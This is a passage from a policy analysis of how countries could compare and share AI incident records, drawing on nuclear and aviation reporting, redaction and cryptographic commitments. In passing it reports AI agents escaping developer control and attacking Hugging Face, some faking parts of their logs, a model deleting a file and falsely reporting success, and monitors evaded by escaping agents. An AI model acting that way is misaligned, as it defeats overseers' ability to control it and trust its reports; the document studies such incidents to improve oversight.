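Two countries' reporting rules can differ in more than how they treat near misses. Wei and Heim list seven dimensions of a reporting system, including who submits reports, who receives them, whether reporting is compulsory and whether reporters stay anonymous. Changing any of these could change a country's count, even if its agents behaved as before.

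### What is AI's equivalent of a flight hour?

The A and B example only works if somebody has counted the hours of agent use. Nuclear analysts have an easier job, because governments know how many reactors there are. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, divided the number of costly nuclear accidents by the number of reactors in operation and found that the rate had fallen since the 1970s. An AI model has no fixed capacity. It can answer one question or run as thousands of agents at once, and usually only the companies involved know which.

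| Unit | Where it is useful | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours | Agents working for customers or inside the developer | A faster model does the same work in fewer hours |
| Tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write | Developers already count them for billing | A model that reasons at length uses more of them for the same task |
| Users | Harm to people who talk to chatbots | One user asks for a recipe while another runs a hundred agents |
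| Training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model | Incidents during training | It has little to do with how much people use the model afterwards |
| Number of test runs | Escapes and other failures during evaluations | A run may last a minute or a week, with or without internet access |

AI agents keep getting faster, and the first problem in the table would make that progress look like a decline in safety. Suppose that agents complete a million tasks, each taking two hours, and cause ten incidents. That is five incidents per million hours. If the next model does the same tasks in one hour each and also causes ten incidents, the rate doubles to ten per million hours, although customers get the same work and the same number of failures.

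Developers have already published figures in different units. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, some 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found severe potential to disempower the user in fewer than one in 1,000. Counting users gives a different rate from counting conversations. If 1,000 people have ten conversations each and one conversation goes badly, the rate is 0.1 per cent of users but 0.01 per cent of conversations. The two companies also looked for different problems, so converting the units would not make the figures comparable.

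AI incident rates need more than one unit of exposure. Agent-hours are probably the best unit for use by customers and staff, and test runs for evaluations, with a separate total for each. Developers should also separate the hours in which agents could reach outside systems from those in which they could not. Otherwise, a country with 100 incidents in 100 million hours with outside access could add 900 million hours of agents sorting spreadsheets offline, and its rate would fall by 90 per cent without any improvement in safety.

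These totals would also be hard to check. A government can count another country's reactors, but it has to accept a developer's word for its agent-hours, and developers have a reason to overstate them because a larger total lowers the incident rate. Companies may not want to publish such figures, since competitors could use them to learn how the business is doing. Rounded figures might satisfy both governments and companies, because a 20 per cent error in exposure matters little when disclosure rates may differ by a factor of two.

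### A few companies with customers everywhere

A country's aviation record combines reports from many airlines, but its record of frontier AI incidents may come from only three or four developers, and one of them may account for most of the reports. Suppose a country reports 100 incidents, 70 of them from one company. If that company starts using a better monitor and doubles its reports, the national total rises by 70 per cent although nothing else has changed. An official would learn more by comparing that company with a similar one abroad than by comparing the two countries.

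Developers also sell the same model in many countries, so its incidents and hours of use can end up in different countries' records. Suppose an American developer's agents work 100 million hours at home, with ten incidents, and 400 million hours abroad, with 40. The rate is ten incidents per 100 million hours in both places. But if the developer reports all 50 incidents to American regulators and an analyst divides them by American hours, the rate appears to be 50. If foreign regulators keep their 40 reports and the analyst divides the ten American incidents by worldwide hours, the rate appears to be two.

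Nuclear regulators face a similar problem when a package of radioactive material crosses several countries. Their rule is that only one country should file the report. This is usually the country where someone suffered actual consequences, or the country that sent the package if only the paperwork or packaging failed. Under a similar rule for AI, the country where harm happened could report it and the developer's country could report near misses, provided that both used the same case number.

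A model used worldwide can also help show how countries differ in noticing and reporting failures. Suppose people in two countries use the same version of a model for similar work, and one country reports eight failures per 100 million hours while the other reports one. The model is unlikely to be the reason. It is more likely that people in the first country notice more failures or are more willing to report them. Singapore's proposed pilot could provide data for such comparisons, because it would collect reports from users in several countries.

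### How the nuclear scale works

Nuclear regulators have had a common severity scale, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), since 1990. Experts convened by the IAEA and the NEA developed it after accidents in the 1980s drew worldwide press attention, and modelled it partly on scales already in use in France and Japan. The IAEA's *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) defines seven levels, each roughly ten times as severe as the one below.

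| Level | Name | Example or meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Major accident | Chernobyl, 1986 |
| 6 | Serious accident | About ten times as severe as Level 5 |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | One death from radiation |
| 3 | Serious incident | The highest level for an event without actual consequences |
| 2 | Incident | The lowest level that states normally share abroad |
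| 1 | Anomaly | Weakened safeguards only |
| 0 | Below scale | No safety significance |

Under the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), an official rates each event by its effect on people and the environment, on the barriers that contain radioactive material, and on the layers of safeguards that should prevent an accident. The highest of the three ratings becomes the event's level. Because INES rates the effect on safeguards, it covers near misses. An official may also add one level if the event exposed problems with safety culture.

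Taking part in the nuclear event scale is voluntary, and each state rates the events on its own territory. Almost 80 states have appointed officers for this, according to the IAEA's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, does not require plants to use the scale. It rates events itself and sends the IAEA those at Level 2 or above, and any others that attract international interest.

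INES tells the public quickly how serious an event is, and its manual warns against using it to compare countries. The manual explains that countries have different rules for publicising minor events and that officials struggle to draw a consistent line between Level 0 and Level 1. Events at Level 2 and above are more comparable, but there are too few of them for meaningful statistics. The A and B example had the same problem, since the large counts depended on local rules and the comparable counts were small.

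The IAEA's *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2014) also notes that some operators had used the ratings as performance indicators, and warns that the more they did so, the more pressure there might be to justify a lower rating. If a foreign government used ratings to judge a country's AI developers, whoever assigned the ratings would face the same pressure.

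The 2014 guidance also describes INES as measuring how far an event degraded the approved design, not whether that design was adequate. This gap is tolerable for reactors because regulators approve their designs separately, but it would cause trouble in AI, where nobody does the equivalent for a developer's test environment. If a developer approved a test with live internet access and no limit on what the agent could do there, an agent that misused the access might bypass no safeguard, and a scale built like INES could give the event a low rating.

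### The dispute over Fukushima's rating

After the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011, several reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan lost their cooling. The Japanese regulator first announced a Level 4 rating, then on 18 March rated Units 1, 2 and 3 separately at Level 5. On 12 April it replaced these ratings with a single Level 7. According to the IAEA's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Update Log* (2011), the regulator now counted the three units as one event and based the rating on their estimated total release of radioactivity. A tally of Japanese accidents would have fallen from three to one between 11 and 12 April.

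Albright and Walrond, in *Characterizing the Crisis at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station*, objected to rating the reactors separately because they formed a collective hazard. Under the IAEA's later guidance, when several units on one site release radioactivity, officials should add up the releases and give one rating. If the damage stays inside the plant, they should rate each unit separately.

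Merrifield (2011), in *Was Fukushima Rated Correctly on INES?*, noted that the new rating also heightened international concern that the situation might get worse. On the day of the announcement, however, the IAEA was reporting early signs of recovery in the plant's electrical power and instruments. The rating had risen because the regulator now had a better estimate of past releases. The IAEA later judged that, in the first days, no one could have rated the accident more precisely than somewhere between Levels 3 and 7.

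Fukushima and Chernobyl share Level 7, which has no upper limit, although Japan estimated that Fukushima had released about a tenth as much radioactivity. Richard Wakeford, an epidemiologist quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the raised severity rating at Fukushima*, pointed out that Chernobyl's radiological impact was much greater. Wheatley and colleagues measured financial damage instead and calculated that Fukushima would need a level between 10 and 11 to be consistent with the scale's lower ratings. A single number therefore cannot express Fukushima's severity, which was lower than its rating suggests in radiological terms and far higher in financial terms.

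Dalton (2012), in *INES 'Did Not Play Its Part' In Fukushima-Daiichi Communications*, reported that Denis Flory, then the IAEA's head of nuclear safety, said INES had not played its part as a communications tool during the accident. The 2014 guidance followed, and in 2018 officials from 51 states reviewed a draft of a new manual. By 2018, nuclear regulators had been working on the scale for 28 years and had agreed units of radiation to measure against. AI has no such units, and its officials would be starting with much less.

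### The OECD's common form

The OECD's attempt at common terms for AI incidents is a reporting form rather than a rating scale. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) collected 88 possible fields from four existing sources, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's portal for product recalls. They kept the ten fields that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 others that they thought essential, making 29 in all.

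Seven of the 29 fields are mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, who is submitting the report, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. The rest are optional, so a valid report could omit the date, the country, the name of the model, the developer and the action taken. The form has a field for when the incident first occurred but not for when anyone discovered it, so even a complete report would not show how long a failure went unnoticed. It also has no field for exposure. The nearest is "breadth of deployment", whose options range from a pilot project to widespread use across sectors or countries.

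These gaps matter less for the form's purpose of letting anyone, including members of the public, report an incident to a shared monitor. A victim rarely knows the model's version or when its developer noticed the failure. The OECD allows national authorities to make more fields mandatory, and a government collecting reports from developers could easily require the dates and the corrective action. But if each government added different fields, the records would be comparable only on the original seven, of which severity and harm type depend on the reporter's judgement.

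### Deciding which incidents concern other countries

Gomez and colleagues, who are mostly from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, propose a procedure for sorting incidents by whether other countries need to know. An assessor goes through eight criteria in order:

1. Did AI contribute to the incident?
2. Does the incident fall outside the rules, as military uses often do?
3. Did a model help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did someone steal its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or did its developer lose control of it?
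4. Does it share a cause with earlier incidents?
5. Has it caused harm of a recognised type, at Level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require other countries' help?
7. Has it done permanent damage that affects other countries?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

The assessor escalates the incident to international coordination, alerts others, or discards it. If the incident meets the third criterion, the assessor escalates it at once, without waiting for evidence of harm. The researchers borrowed this approach from the World Health Organization, whose rules require countries to report even a single case of smallpox. The Hugging Face breach happened after they had finished their assessment, but the loss of control over OpenAI's agents, which did not meet California's threshold, would presumably have met the third criterion on the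 first day.

The researchers tried the procedure on ten incidents and some variations. They escalated five, issued alerts for two and discarded three. One alert concerned Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, where security researchers got into an exposed database in under three minutes and found about 1.5 million access tokens. Little harm followed, but criminals could have done a great deal of harm with the tokens, so the incident was classed as a near miss.

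The harder cases involved many small harms. Users of Grok, a chatbot made by the American company xAI, used it to create sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. No single image would have reached the severity threshold, so the researchers escalated the case only by treating the images as one cluster. Japan's regulator made the same decision about what to count as one event at Fukushima. The researchers' account of how the case passed the threshold is not entirely consistent, because they also report that it never reached Level 4 in any one category of harm. The published scale had numerical descriptions for other kinds of damage, but none that suited humiliation or distress, and no method for adding up moderate harms across categories.

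Ten incidents are too few to show that the procedure would work in practice, and the researchers acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some of them differently. They did not have assessors from different countries rate the same cases separately, which would be a useful and inexpensive experiment. If American, Chinese and French officials rated the same 50 case descriptions and agreed on only 30, the results would show how much of any difference between national files came from the raters.

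Gomez and colleagues also recommend setting a baseline for ongoing harms, such as a steady number of distressed chatbot users, and escalating when the rate changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. This would make comparison between countries less important. If one developer counted conversations and another counted users, each could report that its rate had suddenly doubled, and a foreign reader could act on either report without converting the units.

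### What makes AI records inconsistent

Sidhu and colleagues explain why records would differ even if every government wanted to standardise them. They compare the reporting fields of the European Commission, the OECD, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Commission asks for the product's identification number, the Georgetown centre asks for technical documents about the model, and the OECD focuses more on how people were using it. The Commission asks how many users an incident affected, while the OECD also counts people who never used the system. If a self-driving car hit a pedestrian, the Commission's form could therefore show no affected users, while the OECD's showed one affected person.

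Dates can be ambiguous too. The Commission asks for an end date but doesn't specify whether that means the day the developer fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. If a model leaked patients' records, those two days could be years apart. Sidhu and colleagues propose a template that defines the end date as the day the system returned to normal and has the reporter mark each date as known, estimated or unknown. Initial, follow-up and final reports would share one case number, so a reader could see what the developer had revised.

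Harm classifications are even less settled. Georgetown's scheme separates tangible harm, such as an injury, from intangible harm, while the MIT AI Risk Repository sorts incidents into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The AI Incident Database hosts several schemes, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. Sidhu and colleagues do not consider this variety a defect in itself, because people use different schemes to answer different questions. Categories also become outdated. A scheme based on the AI methods of ten years ago would put most of today's incidents under "other", but replacing it would prevent comparison with earlier years.

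Their paper also contains some evidence on detection. In a study of cloud services that run generative AI, people reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents, and automated monitors caught the rest. Sidhu and colleagues also surveyed the published safety policies of 11 developers, and found that only Microsoft and Nvidia clearly described a way to trace what happens to their models in other companies' products. The policies may not match what the companies do internally, and the survey included no Chinese developer, so officials cannot use it to compare US and Chinese detection rates.

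### Which fields could countries standardise first?

Governments could start with facts that a developer can look up and that leave little room for argument. An official should be able to find at least these in every record, whichever country it comes from:

- when the incident began, when somebody discovered it and when the developer reported it, each marked as known, estimated or unknown
- whether the developer's software, its staff or an outsider found it
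- whether it harmed anyone outside the developer
- whether the model was in training, in a test, in internal use or with a customer
- the model's name and version
- how many times the same failure occurred, under a single case number

Governments could do all of this without agreeing on reporting thresholds, which would take a change of law in several countries. Country A could keep recording near misses while B ignored them, and as long as A labelled them, an official could set those 100 reports aside and compare the rest. Under the last item, the false visa applications would be recorded as one case with 20 occurrences.

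The most contentious item is whether anyone was harmed, because countries disagree about intangible harm. A yes-or-no answer is still much easier to agree on than a level of severity. Governments could begin by recording death, injury, financial loss and unauthorised access to someone else's system, all of which leave evidence, and add distress and loss of dignity once they have a better way to measure them.

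The next step should be to share data on exposure, such as tokens and test runs. Developers already count these for their own purposes, so the remaining work is mostly agreeing on units and persuading companies to release the totals. Until then, officials should compare each developer with its own past record and avoid ranking countries.

Severity and root cause should come last, although ministers most want to know about them. The European Union's rules for banks offer a model for severity because they use things a company can measure instead of adjectives. They treat an incident as significant if it affects more than 10 per cent of users or 100,000 clients, lasts more than 24 hours, costs more than €100,000 or reaches two or more member states. Similar thresholds for AI could not cover an agent that escaped and did nothing, so officials would still have to judge separately what it might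 have done.

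## What is left of a record once national-security secrets are removed?

Even if every government used the same form for AI incidents, each would remove whatever it thought too dangerous to share with other countries. Singapore's proposal and the Paris Call both allow for this. A few deletions would do little harm if they were random, but records of serious incidents usually contain the most secrets, so redaction, the removal of parts of a record or of whole records before sharing, tends to take out the evidence that other countries most want.

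### What would a government withhold?

A full record of the Hugging Face breach, written when it happened, would have revealed two unfixed software flaws, how well OpenAI's models could hack with their filters off, and a route through the company's research network. The table lists the main reasons for withholding information, with a rough estimate of how long each one applies.

| What the record contains | What a rival could do with it | When the danger passes |
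|---|---|---|
| An unpatched software flaw | Break into other systems that run the same software | Once most users have installed a fix |
| Evidence of a model's capabilities, such as the steps of a successful attack | Copy the method, or learn what is now possible | Within months, as newer models overtake it |
| A laboratory's defences | Plan a theft of its models, or evade its monitors | Once the laboratory has rebuilt them |
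| Biological or chemical hazards, such as a recipe that a model gave a user | Make a weapon | Perhaps never |
| Military and intelligence uses | Learn which agencies use which model, and where it fails | After years or decades |
| Trade secrets | Help its own companies to catch up | After a year or two |

Events in October 2026 showed the danger of disclosing flaws too early. AI tools had found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that much of the web runs on, and the details became public before the fixes were ready. *Millions of hacking attempts as companies, governments rush to patch PHP flaws* (2026) describes emergency shutdowns of banking, rail and tax services from Tokyo to Helsinki. A week after the fixes came out, *China-Linked Hackers Exploit PHP2Shell to Root Firewalls* (Arghire, 2026) reported that hackers linked to China had combined the PHP flaws with another exploit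 and broken into two servers of an organisation affiliated with the US government.

Secrets about capabilities and defences are harder to separate from the lesson of an incident. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises Jeffrey Ding's study of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that governments could share the more complex safety technologies only when they trusted each other a great deal, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. The same is probably true of AI incidents. Advice to switch off internet access during a test reveals almost nothing sensitive, but a good explanation of how a monitor missed an escaping agent would also help someone evade that monitor.

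Details of biological hazards look more alarming but are easier to remove. A country could leave the recipe out of a record and still report that a model gave a user instructions for making a toxin, that a filter caught them 40 minutes later, and why the filter was slow.

Of the reasons for withholding information, trade secrecy is the easiest to abuse, because a company can call almost any internal detail a trade secret. But companies also report less when they fear their secrets will be exposed. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incidents involving AI agents, gives the example of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which still has no system for verifying that members comply. The United States rejected a draft system in 2001, partly to protect its companies' confidential information.

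### China's rule on software flaws

A government also has to consider where a record will go after another country receives it. For example, Chinese and American officials describe the purpose of China's 2021 rule on software flaws very differently.

Under the rule, a company that learns of a flaw in its product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Unless the ministry agrees, researchers may not publish the details until the company has had a reasonable chance to fix the flaw, and they may not publish tools for exploiting it (The Record, *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*). The rule's official purpose is to get flaws fixed promptly and help users take precautions (Mok 2021, *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*). *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), by the USCC, a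 commission that advises the US Congress, instead cites the rule as evidence that China follows different rules in cyberspace.

Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, traced what happens to the reports. The ministry must pass them to the police ministry and to China's national centre for responding to cyberattacks. That centre runs a database whose partners include a contractor to the Chinese military and an office of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Flaws that companies report for fixing can therefore reach organisations that attack foreign networks.

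The evidence that these organisations use them is circumstantial. In 2022 Microsoft noticed that hacking groups based in China were using more previously unknown flaws. It thought the rule was a likely cause, but had less than a year of data. The centre's public list of flaws in industrial control systems grew by a few hundred a year from 2018 to 2020 but by only ten in 2022, which suggests that the ministry was receiving reports without passing them to the manufacturers. Cary and Del Rosso also think the system probably strengthens Chinese defences. If security companies can read the reports, they can learn to detect an attack before a fix exists, but the two researchers could not confirm that the companies have access.

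Microsoft has already had to decide how much to tell Chinese companies about flaws in its products. It gives security companies around the world, including at least a dozen in China, early notice of these flaws so that they can protect their customers. In July 2025, attackers whom Microsoft linked to the Chinese state broke into more than 400 agencies and companies through SharePoint, its document-sharing software. The victims included the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, points out that Microsoft had sent the security companies information about the flaw three times between 24 June and 7 July, the day the attacks began.

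The timing is suspicious but does not prove a leak. A Microsoft spokesman said there were several theories about the cause, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025). Even so, Microsoft now gives partners in countries that require them to report flaws to the government only a general description, at the same time as the fix, without sample code that demonstrates the flaw. An American official sending AI incident records to Beijing would probably limit the detail in much the same way.

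Chinese officials have similar reasons to be careful. The US National Security Agency, which receives reports under the American practices of October 2026, also breaks into foreign networks. It reportedly kept a flaw in Windows to itself for more than five years, until somebody leaked its tool for exploiting the flaw in 2017. The WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals, soon used that tool.

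That leak also illustrates a warning that Katie Moussouris, the head of an American security company, gave The Record in 2021. She said the biggest danger was that other countries would copy China's rule, because each government would then hold a store of unpatched flaws that its adversaries could steal. An international archive of complete AI incident records would be such a store. China's collection system is still running. TMTPost's *首批18家网络产品安全漏洞收集平台签署自律公约* (2026) reports that the ministry's platform and 18 others that collect flaws signed a code of practice on 10 November.

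### How redaction distorts the numbers

Country A from the earlier comparison recorded 120 events in 600 million hours of AI agent use, and 20 of them caused harm. Suppose its government withholds 30 of the records, including 12 of the harmful ones.

| | Full record | After redaction |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 120 | 90 |
| Near misses | 100 | 82 |
| Harmful events | 20 | 8 |
| Harmful events per 100 million hours | 3.3 | 1.3 |

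Country B withheld nothing and has a rate of 5. Country A's rate is two-thirds of B's on the full record, but after redaction it appears to be barely a quarter.

A's officials may not have meant to mislead anyone. They withheld 60 per cent of the harmful events because an agent that does harm has usually got into a real system, often through a flaw that other systems share, and the victim may be a bank or a ministry that wants privacy. They withheld only 18 per cent of the near misses, which include events such as blocked web requests that involve no breached system, shared flaw or victim.

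A reader who corrects for the 30 missing records by assuming they resemble the rest will still get only about half the true rate. Multiplying the eight visible harmful events by 120/90 gives about 11, or 1.8 per 100 million hours.

The reader also cannot tell whether a government withheld records to protect security or to avoid embarrassment. One government might withhold 12 harmful events because each exposed an unpatched flaw, and another because each embarrassed a company it wanted to protect. Both would hand over the same 90 records with the same explanation. An official who judges every gap the same way will either wrongly suspect the first government or wrongly trust the second.

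### Military aircraft and reactors

International agreements on aviation and nuclear power dealt with military secrets by leaving the armed forces out. The Chicago Convention does not cover military, customs or police aircraft, so Annex 13 gives no foreign country the right to join the inquiry into a fighter crash. The Convention on Nuclear Safety covers only civil power plants on land. The early-notification convention is broader. It applies to reactors wherever they are, and the five recognised nuclear-weapon states have said they would also report accidents with nuclear weapons.

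These exclusions do not bother people who read civil records for lessons very much, because the boundary is easy to see and an airline does not need to know why a fighter plane crashed. Foreign governments have been much more suspicious when a military secret affected something they cared about.

In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean Air Lines passenger jet that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. The Soviet Union claimed the aircraft had been spying. It recovered the flight recorders but denied having them, so ICAO investigated without them. Soviet memos that Russia released in 1992 showed that officials had withheld the recorders because the data did not support their account. ICAO received the recorders the following year, and their data pointed to a navigational error that the crew had not noticed.

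Suspicion grew more quickly after an explosion killed five nuclear specialists at a Russian naval missile range near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, in August 2019. Radiation rose briefly in a nearby city. Within days, several Russian stations stopped sending data to the international organisation in Vienna that monitors for nuclear tests, and a Russian deputy foreign minister said that the country supplied such data voluntarily. American officials still concluded that the cause was a nuclear reaction during the recovery of a nuclear-powered missile, and the missing data probably made others more willing to believe them.

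Allies have tolerated more secrecy, but they check too. The US Navy does not show Japan the reactor designs of the warships that visit Japanese ports, and Japan does its own radioactivity monitoring there. In 1968 its monitors found unusual readings near the submarine *Swordfish* at Sasebo, and Prime Minister Eisaku Satō said that nuclear-powered ships could not return until the United States guaranteed their safety. In August 2008 the United States admitted that another submarine, the *Houston*, had leaked slightly radioactive water while visiting Japan. A nuclear-powered aircraft carrier moved to its new base at Yokosuka the next month anyway. Japan could accept the secrecy because its own instruments measured the harm it feared. No government has an equivalent way to detect AI incidents inside a foreign laboratory or defence ministry.

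### When soldiers and civilians use the same model

The boundary between civilian and military use is less clear for AI, because a developer can sell the same general-purpose model to a bank and to an army. Laws already reflect this difficulty. The definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53 excludes the lawful activity of the federal government, according to the California State Assembly. If an agent working for the American military deceived its developer, the company could argue that the law did not require it to report the incident.

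Governments could share any weakness that also exists in the civilian version of a model, without naming the user who found it. If a defence ministry noticed that a model sometimes deletes a file it cannot open and then reports success, the developer could describe the fault and the fix without mentioning the ministry. This would be better than withholding every incident that happens in military service, which is simple but may hide weaknesses that also affect millions of civilian users. It would also be better than excluding every model that armed forces use, which might remove most of the leading ones.

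That rule would not cover failures that occur only in a military version of a model, such as one without the usual filters. OpenAI's models were running without their usual filters when they attacked Hugging Face, so a military customer could plausibly have a similar incident. Foreign readers would probably never see the record.

A country that removes military incidents from its record must also remove the military hours. Suppose 100 million of country A's 600 million hours and five of its 20 harmful events were military. The civilian rate is then 15 events in 500 million hours, or 3 per 100 million. Dividing by all 600 million hours would understate the rate at 2.5.

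Aviation also offers a precedent for investigating military incidents with civilian victims. In January 2025 an American army helicopter collided with an airliner near Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board, a civilian agency, examined the army's part in the accident as well as the airline's and the controllers'. A similar rule would let civilian officials investigate when a military AI agent damaged a hospital's systems.

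### Two versions, delays and counts

Many systems keep a full record for a few readers and publish a shorter one. *Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests different levels of detail for a public report, someone trying to reproduce a failure, and a court. Standard reports would avoid narrative and use broad categories that each cover many incidents. Such reports would protect secrets well but remove most of the evidence that a developer had understood its failure.

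Most of the basic facts that governments could standardise first, such as dates and who found the failure, are of little use to an attacker. A redacted record of the Hugging Face breach could omit both flaws and still show that the victim noticed first.

Readers also need to see where something is missing. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that developers may redact the safety documents they publish, but must justify the redactions on grounds such as trade secrets or cybersecurity and keep the full text for five years. Governments could apply the same rules to incident records, so that a reader could ask for a deleted passage once the reason for deleting it no longer applies.

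Delaying a record's release can protect secrets that expire, but officials have to choose the right date. Attacks on PHP continued after its developers had released fixes, because many users had not installed them. A record describing such a flaw should wait until most users have installed the fix. The date also has to be fixed in advance, so that no one can extend the delay while the flaw is being exploited. Cary and Del Rosso recall that Recorded Future, a security company, found in 2017 that a flaw database run by Chinese intelligence had probably delayed publishing serious flaws while hackers exploited them.

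Publishing the number of withheld records reveals very little secret information. If country A announced that it had withheld 30, a reader would know that it had between 8 and 38 harmful events, or between 1.3 and 6.3 per 100 million hours. Since country B's rate of 5 lies inside that range, the reader could no longer assume that A was safer. If A added that 12 of the 30 were harmful, the reader could calculate A's true rate of 3.3 without learning about any specific flaw.

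A could also divide the 30 by reason, for example 14 for unpatched flaws, nine for military use and seven for trade secrets. A year later, when fixes should exist, other governments could ask how many of the 14 it had released. The figures might themselves reveal sensitive information, such as a sudden rise in military use, but A could reduce this risk by combining several years. The more serious weakness is that readers would have to trust A's figures without being able to check them.

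### Who could read everything?

A neutral body could check A's figures by reading all 120 records. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes a dedicated organisation for sharing information about AI security incidents and near misses, like the centres through which banks and power companies warn one another. It argues that companies would keep taking part only if the organisation had clear governance, transparent decisions and visible benefits for them. In A's case, the organisation's staff would confirm that each of the 30 records was withheld for a permitted reason and publish the corrected rate of harm.

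Rival governments might not agree on whom to employ to read the records, and full copies would attract spies. The staff could reduce the risk of spying by reading the records at the developer's or regulator's offices and taking away only the totals.

Microsoft tried something similar in 2003, when it began letting Chinese officials inspect its source code to give them confidence that Windows had no hidden backdoors. The company says nobody has visited its inspection centres in China since 2019, and it has closed them. It did not explain why the visits stopped, but inspections can reassure a government only while it keeps sending inspectors.

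### Cryptographic commitments

A cryptographic commitment lets a government keep a record secret now and prove later that it has not altered it. Philippe, Glaser and Felten designed such a scheme for North Korea in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*. The United States wanted a complete list of North Korean nuclear sites at the start of negotiations, and North Korea feared that the list would be used to choose targets. Country A could commit to its 120 incident records in the same way.

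1. A's officials add a long random number to each record, so that nobody can discover the contents by guessing them and testing each guess.
2. They run each record through a hash function, a calculation that turns a text of any length into a short string, often of 256 bits. Changing one comma gives a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the text from the string or find a second text that produces it.
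3. They join the strings in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat until only one string remains. With eight blank entries to bring the total to 128, this takes seven rounds.
4. They publish the final string, which serves as a fingerprint of the whole file and reveals nothing about its contents.
5. Two years later, when the flaw in record 57 is no longer dangerous, they release that record with its random number and seven of the intermediate strings.
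6. Any reader can now recalculate the fingerprint. If it matches the published one, record 57 was in the file two years earlier, word for word. The other records stay secret.

A record can also have two layers. The outer layer could contain the date, the reason for withholding, whether anyone was harmed, and the hash of a more detailed inner layer. A could then open the outer layers of all 30 withheld records immediately and the inner ones as the secrets expired. If each year's fingerprint also covered the previous year's, A could not replace an old file without being noticed. Governments that distrust each other's hash functions could combine two of them, since a suitable combination is secure as long as either one is.

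Somebody other than A should choose which records to open, because A would start with the least embarrassing. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, suggests that a state limiting its missiles could use public random numbers to select the silos it shows to be empty. Random numbers could likewise select six of A's 30 withheld records for a neutral reader. If A had withheld ten of the 30 without good reason, the chance that none of those ten would be among the six is only about one in 15.

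The commitment cannot prove that a record is true or that every incident has one. A developer that never noticed an escape, or decided not to write it down, could still publish a valid fingerprint of the records it did write. Philippe and colleagues rely on inspections to solve this problem. They divide North Korea into a grid of 151,200 points and give every point its own entry, even where there is no site. If the Americans suspected activity at a point, North Korea would have to prove what it had entered there, and inspectors would visit if the entry was blank.

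AI incidents have no map to divide up, so the nearest equivalent would be an entry for every run of every agent, recording whether anything went wrong. A foreign ministry that found an agent in its systems could then ask the developer to open the entry for that run. But the ministry would first have to trace the agent to a developer, which Hugging Face could not do for five days. The entry would also be only as reliable as the log behind it. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face breach faked parts of their logs, and a fingerprint of a log made after that would match the faked version.
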